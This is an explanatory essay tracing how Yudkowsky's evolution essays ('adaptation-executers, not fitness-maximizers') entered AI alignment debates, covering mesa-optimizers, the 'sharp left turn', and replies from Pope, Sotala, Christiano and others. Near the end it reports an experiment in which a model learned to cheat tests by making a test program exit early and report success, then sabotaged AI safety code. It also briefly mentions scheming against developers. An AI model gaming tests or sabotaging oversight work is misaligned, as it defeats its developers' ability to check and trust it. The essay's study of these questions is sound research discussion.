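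Samuelson and Swinkels prove that an agent who fully understands how the world works does best if she cares only about descendants, but that an agent with an imperfect understanding almost always does better if she also values some actions for their own sake.

That supports Yudkowsky's view of what is possible, but it also makes his explanation look incomplete. He says the splintering happened mainly because evolution is "stupid in an absolute sense". In the model, separate desires help any agent who makes mistakes of this kind, however cleverly the rest of her was designed. He could reply that a good designer would correct the forager's beliefs about famine and leave her desires alone. Samuelson and Swinkels rule this out by assuming that she must use the same rule to turn all her evidence into estimates, and they admit that the problem becomes trivial without that assumption.

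They defend it with an argument much like his. If some people like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour the right degree of liking without anyone knowing why carrots help. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and all its effects on the body would take a far larger search. They estimate that the basics of grammar, which humans do seem to know partly by instinct, could fit in a couple of dozen pages, while even today's rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands. Similarly, mutations can easily make the sexual urge stronger or weaker, but are much less likely to produce a person born knowing that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time.

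The model also gives a reason why people have some desires and not others. An agent doesn't need an evolved taste for something whose benefits it already understands. For example, someone who likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need a separate taste for courtship. Rayo and Robson, in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, likewise reject the common view that the strength of a desire is proportional to what it contributes to fitness.

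Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that even some temptations that Yudkowsky's cookie example would lead readers to blame on modern life could be good design for the ancestral environment. For example, cashews are harder to resist on the table than in the pantry. This could be useful because a person's judgement about whether to go hunting is often more reliable than her judgement that she can safely pass up food in front of her.

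Fourteen years after the essay appeared, a reader argued that a pure fitness-maximizer would need more computation and would have to rediscover rules of thumb such as "excessive pain is bad" to survive. Another replied that Yudkowsky had already supplied the rules in his library of strategies. That answers the point about rediscovery, but the creature would still need a brain that could store and consult the library. Samuelson and Swinkels mention two drawbacks of the human brain, the energy it uses and the danger that babies' large heads pose to their mothers.

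### Executing and maximizing

One of Yudkowsky's readers objected in 2007 that the slogan confuses two levels of explanation. Calling organisms adaptation-executers, he wrote, is like calling IBM's chess computer Deep Blue an "instruction executor" and denying that it tries to reach good positions, when executing instructions is how it tries. In his view, organisms maximize the fitness they expect, and their expectations are sometimes wrong, as Deep Blue's are when it loses.

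Another reader answered that Deep Blue calculates the value of its position, whereas animals think about food and mates. The objector said that only behaviour matters, so an animal that acts roughly like a maximizer of expected fitness can be called one. A third reader brought up people who deliberately have no children, and wrote that if the theory can explain them, it can explain anything.

The objector is right that an organism could be both an adaptation-executer and a fitness-maximizer. If selection had built Yudkowsky's reproductive consequentialist, its planning would itself be an adaptation that it executed. Tooby and Cosmides allow for mechanisms that pursue goals other than fitness, so the "not" in "adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers" applies more to "fitness" than to "maximizers".

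We can tell whether fitness is an animal's goal by what the animal does when a lesser aim no longer serves fitness. Deep Blue values a knight at about three pawns, but it will give up the knight if its search finds that doing so forces checkmate. A couple who learn that a condom prevents conception don't usually lose interest in it, and may buy it for that reason. The objector argued elsewhere that brains do combine their separate desires into the single goal of fitness, citing people who realize that rich food is bad for them and resist it. But such people mostly want to be healthy or attractive. They are weighing one desire against another, and few are thinking about how many grandchildren they will have.

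Contraception is a less clear example than Yudkowsky suggests. One reader pointed out that sex also bonds human couples, who need each other's help through the long years of raising a child, so sex that produces no baby may still have raised ancestors' fitness. This explains why people have no instinctive horror of such sex, but not why some couples use contraception all their lives and never have a child.

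Other readers noted that many people do want children for their own sake, and some go to sperm banks to have them. Now that people can easily have sex without having children, selection should favour this desire more strongly than before. Yudkowsky partly agrees, allowing that evolution might produce true fitness-maximizers if it ran for another billion years. But a wish for two children is one desire among many, and people generally stop having children once they have satisfied it. One commenter worked out how a person might live as a pure reproductive consequentialist, including donating sperm and giving up sex that had no chance of producing a child, then said he had no plans to try it. His example shows that a person can understand the goal well enough to plan around it without wanting to pursue it.

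### Judging evolution by evolved tastes

*Thou Art Godshatter* ends with Yudkowsky's view that it is good that evolution's single criterion split into many desires, "though I'm a human who says so". He contrasts this with a future in which maximally efficient replicators fill the galaxies, which would be dull by the human taste for novelty, complexity, elegance and challenge. He asks "So what?" after admitting that this taste also came from evolution.

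Yudkowsky sees no contradiction because the origin of a standard does not determine what counts as good by that standard. Selection spread the love of music because of its effects on our ancestors, or as a by-product of something else, but loving music does not commit a person to valuing the spread of genes.

A reader asked Yudkowsky why our present view should count for more than that of our descendants if they evolved into fitness-maximizers. Those descendants would laugh at our jumble of desires. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that a future without art, fun or love horrifies him, and that nothing else in the universe would share his horror. He called morality "subjectively objective", meaning that it feels to him like an unalterable fact that love matters more than fitness, but he is the one who feels it. He added that the fitness-maximizers might not mind their own existence, just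 as sociopaths don't mind killing.

This clears him of inconsistency but gives the replicators no reason to change their minds, and he doesn't claim that it does. Another commenter argued that having many desires is not obviously better than having one, which is a more awkward point for the essay. Any creature will be pleased to find the world full of others who like what it likes. A thousand cruel desires would be as splintered as the human ones, and Yudkowsky would presumably hate the result. He is praising the particular set of desires that humans ended up with, including love and music.

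## How the essays entered arguments about AI, and the replies

Yudkowsky's three essays of 11–13 November 2007 explain why people want chocolate and sex more than descendants. He had AI in mind when he wrote them, though they contain no argument about how to train an AI or what a trained AI would want. On 6 December he explained in *Fake Fake Utility Functions* that he had meant to write one post, for 1 November, about people who think they know a single simple goal that would make a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) turn out well. He wanted an example of people misjudging what a simple criterion implies, and the best one he knew was the group selection story, which needed some background on evolution. Then he realised he had never explained why a simple goal would not be enough, so he wrote the essay on godshatter and the ones leading up to it.

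The post he had planned, *Fake Utility Functions*, followed within hours. In it, Yudkowsky argues that a mother's love for her daughter does not derive from any deeper value, and that people have many such separate values. He adds that a superintelligence with all of these values except the wish to run one's own life could produce a future worse than death. Some people had proposed "complexity" as an AI's only goal, and told him that the AI would encourage mothers to love their daughters because the relationship is complex. He answered that an AI with that goal would keep looking for something more complex.

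In this argument, evolution explains why human values are so complicated, and the danger is that a programmer will write down too few of them. Yudkowsky still described the posts that way a year later in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), where he cited them as a warning against giving an AI a list of things that its programmers happen to think are good.

In *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, Yudkowsky (2008) compares AI with evolution. He imagines a tribe that expects a food shortage. Someone might propose that each couple have only one child, but nobody would think of having as many children as possible and eating the neighbours'. People first consider options that humans would like. Natural selection doesn't, and the group selectionists went wrong about predators by overlooking this. Yudkowsky adds that there is a "fairly heavy subtext here about Unfriendly AI". An AI might also search for solutions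 without regard to what people like.

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky uses the difference between executing adaptations and maximizing fitness to argue that other minds need not get bored. Someone who wanted only the best possible dinners over a lifetime would try several restaurants and then go to the best one every night. People get tired of eating at the same place. Boredom made our ancestors explore, which helped them reproduce, and we now want novelty for its own sake. An AI could explore for as long as exploring was useful and then repeat one experience forever. Yudkowsky concludes that a future shaped by minds without detailed human values would contain almost nothing worthwhile. His claim is about which minds are possible, and he doesn't discuss which of them training would produce.

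### Evolution as a model of AI training

Developers train a modern AI rather than writing its goals into it line by line. They start with a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, and score its outputs. They then use a procedure called gradient descent to change the numbers slightly, over and over, in whatever direction improves the score. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues asked what would happen if the resulting network itself searched for ways to reach a goal. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer and warned that its goal might differ from the one its developers had scored it on.

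The blogger Scott Alexander uses evolution to explain the idea in *Willpower, Human and Machine*. He contrasts simple creatures, which evolved fixed behaviours such as growing towards light, with later animals, which evolved drives. For example, he got hunger from evolution, but worked out for himself that he could open the fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese.

Yudkowsky made the comparison part of his case for alarm in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that natural selection had applied one exact criterion for a very long time, yet produced minds that did not pursue it. He also drew a lesson from when this divergence appeared. People still served their genes when they took up farming, and modern contraception came only much later, in a burst of invention that was very brief by evolution's standards. That year Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),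 named the danger the "sharp left turn", meaning a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new subjects but its good behaviour does not. Yudkowsky and Soares put the argument to general readers in chapter 4 of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adding the calorie-free sweetener sucralose to the example of birth control.

The argument in this form contains three claims:

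- **Mismatch:** training a mind for something need not produce a mind that wants it.
- **Widening:** the gap grows as the mind gains abilities that open up new options.
- **Catastrophe:** with a powerful AI, the result would be disastrous for people.

The 2007 essays support mismatch well because humans are a real case of it, though one case can't show how common it is. They give some support to widening, since the taste for sugar did little harm until people could make ice cream. They don't support catastrophe, and Yudkowsky ends the last of them by saying he is glad of how things turned out. The case for catastrophe rests mainly on the argument in *Value is Fragile* that a near miss could lose us almost everything. Soares makes a similar distinction. He thinks it should be uncontroversial that people trade fitness against other things, but he sees more room for argument about whether the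 future would be bad if an AI cared about goodness only in the way that people care about fitness.

### The engineer who would have done better

The analogy between evolution and AI training has a weakness that comes from the 2007 essays themselves. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky says that humans don't pursue fitness directly because evolution couldn't redesign a mind, and that a human engineer would have declared the goal outright. AI has human engineers, so this explanation alone would be reassuring. The analogy only works if the people who train networks share evolution's limitation.

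A member of MIRI's staff has pointed out that programmers never write a line of code that means "give honest answers". They test for something that approximates honesty and keep the systems that do well. The engineer in Yudkowsky's essays could declare a goal because he was writing the mind himself, but nobody writes a neural network that way.

In other respects, AI developers are much better placed than evolution. Early humans had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness, but a language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text about honesty before anyone trains it to be honest. Kaj Sotala, who has written at length about the analogy, argues that developers can train a system towards one explicit goal from the beginning, while evolution had to start with animals too simple to have such a goal.

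The philosopher William MacAskill's main criticism of the book's chapter is that AI developers have advantages evolution lacked. They can observe an AI in many situations, including ones designed to make it misbehave. They can shape one mind in fine detail during training, whereas evolution could only choose among genomes. They can also look inside the network, at least partially, and train against desires for power or self-replication, which evolution strongly rewarded.

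Jeremy Gillen, an AI safety researcher, replied that MacAskill had mistaken one step of the book's argument for the whole. He read Yudkowsky and Soares as using evolution only to show that the link between training and preferences is complicated. He said their pessimism depends on further premises, such as that some of the complications appear only after an AI has thought for a long time or has built other AIs. Another commenter doubted that many readers would understand the chapter so narrowly. He also complained that he couldn't remember any careful discussion in the book of what happens when developers examine their results and adjust. Gillen couldn't remember one either, but he didn't think a general audience needed it.

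Gillen's reading gives the book a better argument, one that depends much less on evolution. The dispute is then about whether developers can find and correct a bad goal in time. Evolution provides little evidence about that, because nobody was inspecting the organisms it produced.

### What evolution trained

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that the comparison between evolution and AI training fails. Selection changes genes, and genes set up a brain that learns. When an animal dies, everything it learned is lost, and selection makes one small change to the next generation's starting point. To copy this, an AI company would have to train a network for billions of steps, delete it, slightly alter the design and begin again.

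Quintin Pope thinks this waste explains the sudden rise of human abilities. A brain that updates itself twice a second would make about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years, while selection takes a single step. Once people could teach their children, some of that learning survived. Even if only one part in 10,000 did, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. AI developers have no comparable waste to recover, because they already put most of their computing power into one large training run. Pope compares evolution to a car company run by insane clowns, whose cars explode because they use landmines as hubcaps, and argues that other carmakers can learn nothing about safety from it.

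Pope also argues that, when it comes to desires, ancestral and modern people are different training runs, because a modern child's brain learns in the modern world from birth. The usual account instead treats humans as minds that were trained on the savanna and then released into a world of supermarkets. Pope's argument works well for sweets. It seems to work less well for contraception, because many women who took the pill when it first went on sale in 1960 had grown up without it. Pope could answer that the rewards their brains had learned from never included fitness, so taking the pill did not depart from anything they had been trained for.

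Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI developments, was unpersuaded. He expects any large enough gain in ability to break every known method of keeping an AI's behaviour acceptable, whatever causes the gain. One respondent said nearly all the evidence was against this, since more capable models had generally been easier to work with. Another asked whether that would still be true of a model scheming against its developers.

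Pope thinks rapid progress could still come from AIs doing AI research or from AIs collecting their own training data. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and expects no pair of them to clash disastrously. He considers AIs collecting their own data the riskier of the two routes, because a model that keeps choosing its data could drift away from human values. So he and Mowshowitz disagree mainly about how well current safety methods will carry over to stronger systems, and people can test that on AI models without settling anything about human prehistory.

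### Whether evolution failed

Jacob Cannell goes further than Pope and says that the human case is good news. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* he measures success by the number of copies of human genes, and by that count he puts humans more than 10,000 times above a typical great ape species. He writes that if intelligence regularly turned minds against reproduction, we should expect to find the ruins of other clever species that had stopped breeding. We find none, but we would also find none if no other species had ever become clever enough to build anything.

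Soares had answered an earlier version of this argument with a thought experiment. Someone offers to kill you and use your atoms to build a creature that does nothing but spread your genes as effectively as possible. Almost everyone would be appalled by the offer, though a fitness-maximizer would be delighted. He adds that parents would still love their children if the children exchanged their genomes for silicon.

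That settles what people want, but Cannell is talking about how things have turned out. His point has some force on the question of catastrophe, because the mismatch between human desires and fitness has so far not been a disaster for human genes.

A reader objected that Cannell was counting a gene's total copies, when selection favours its share of the population. A gene that makes its carriers breed slightly more than their neighbours will spread to every member of the species, even if each copy also makes everybody breed slightly less and the species dies out as a result. Cannell replied that humans are a success by any reasonable measure, and that competition between groups and species also matters. The reader is right about how selection works within a species. By that standard, people who could raise six children and choose to have one are doing badly, however many humans there are.

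Sotala questions whether evolution set a standard that humans could fail to meet. He argues that fitness is a measure of how strongly selection is acting, not a goal of selection. Bacteria may gain from making a poison and its antidote, and later gain from making neither, since both take energy. By contrast, AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, was always rewarded for winning. If evolution kept rewarding different and even opposite things, it makes little sense to say that it trained humans for one goal and got another.

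The leading reply to Sotala accepted most of his biology but argued that the analogy needs only drives abstract enough to leave the method open, not a fixed goal. For most of history nobody could wipe out a disease. Then people eradicated smallpox, driven by the same curiosity, altruism and fear of death as their ancestors, whose behaviour would not have led an observer to expect it. Sotala answered that those ancestors would have understood the project and might have cheered. He accepts that an AI may behave unexpectedly when its circumstances change, but rejects the stronger conclusion that human history shows it will go catastrophically wrong by default, and the smallpox example doesn't support that conclusion.

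### Breeding as a closer comparison

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, thinks animal breeding is a better model, because breeders choose deliberately. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction) would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the range of things people do now. He finds it plausible that, if the smartest of the friendly humans ran the programme carefully, it would break down only at a level far beyond present human abilities.

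The MIRI staff member replied that breeders control only the traits they check. A tiger's bright orange coat is obvious to humans, but its prey can hardly tell orange from green, so nothing selected against the colour. Breeders who wanted pugs got dogs that struggle to breathe. A neural network can vary in far more ways than a dog, and its developers don't know which of those ways they are failing to check.

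A critic of this reply said that it ignored what researchers have learned about neural networks. Gradient descent tends to find simple solutions, so a network is unlikely to have some elaborate hidden character that happens to pass every test. Developers can also specify billions of examples of what they want, and nobody could breed a dog to speak English. The staff member agreed that the bias towards simplicity is real but did not think it was strong enough to rely on. The critic still saw a danger in choosing the wrong data, because the simplest pattern in it may not be the one people intended.

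Muir's hens fit Christiano's view fairly well, since Muir got killers or peaceful layers depending on how he counted the eggs. But he could watch his hens in the cages they were going to live in. Another participant in the debate pointed out that developers can't do this for the case that worries them most, an AI that could really take control of the world. Such an AI would have options it never had as a chatbot, and it might well recognise any rehearsal as fake. We can't learn much from hens or dogs about how behaviour changes when options widen in that way.

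### Evidence from trained models

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (January 2026) argues for dropping the analogy altogether. Once a war is under way, reports from it are a much better basis for estimating its casualties than the average of past wars. Similarly, evolution may have been a reasonable guide in 2005 to how AIs would turn out, but now there are trained AIs to study. The post also develops Pope's point about genes. Perhaps no genome could specify a brain that grows up to care about something as abstract as fitness in every environment. AI training has an easier task because it adjusts the network that will act, so evolution's failure is weak evidence that training will fail too.

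The post does accept that a process which selects for some criterion can produce a mind with other goals. One commenter thought that point had always been enough for the argument. Very different networks can get the same score in training, so no one can predict from the score alone how a network will behave in new conditions. If that is right, the argument for a mismatch doesn't depend on evolution.

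The AI researcher Alex Turner applied Yudkowsky's 2007 distinction between executing adaptations and maximizing fitness to trained networks. His post *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which links to *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. An agent trained this way need not want reward, just as someone who likes sugar need not want descendants. This weakens both the common fear that an AI will inevitably try to seize control of its own reward signal and the hope that it will want whatever its developers reward.

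Anthropic researchers, including Hubinger, published a relevant experiment in November 2025, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test program quit early and report success. Then they rewarded it for passing tests on tasks where they knew cheating would work. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When they had it work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

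In another version, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated on nearly every task, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The two models had earned their rewards in the same way but developed quite different dispositions, which is good evidence for mismatch. The researchers had chosen tasks that allowed cheating and had supplied the methods, so the 12% figure doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training. They also removed most of the wider misbehaviour by changing a few words in the instructions, which evolution could never have done.
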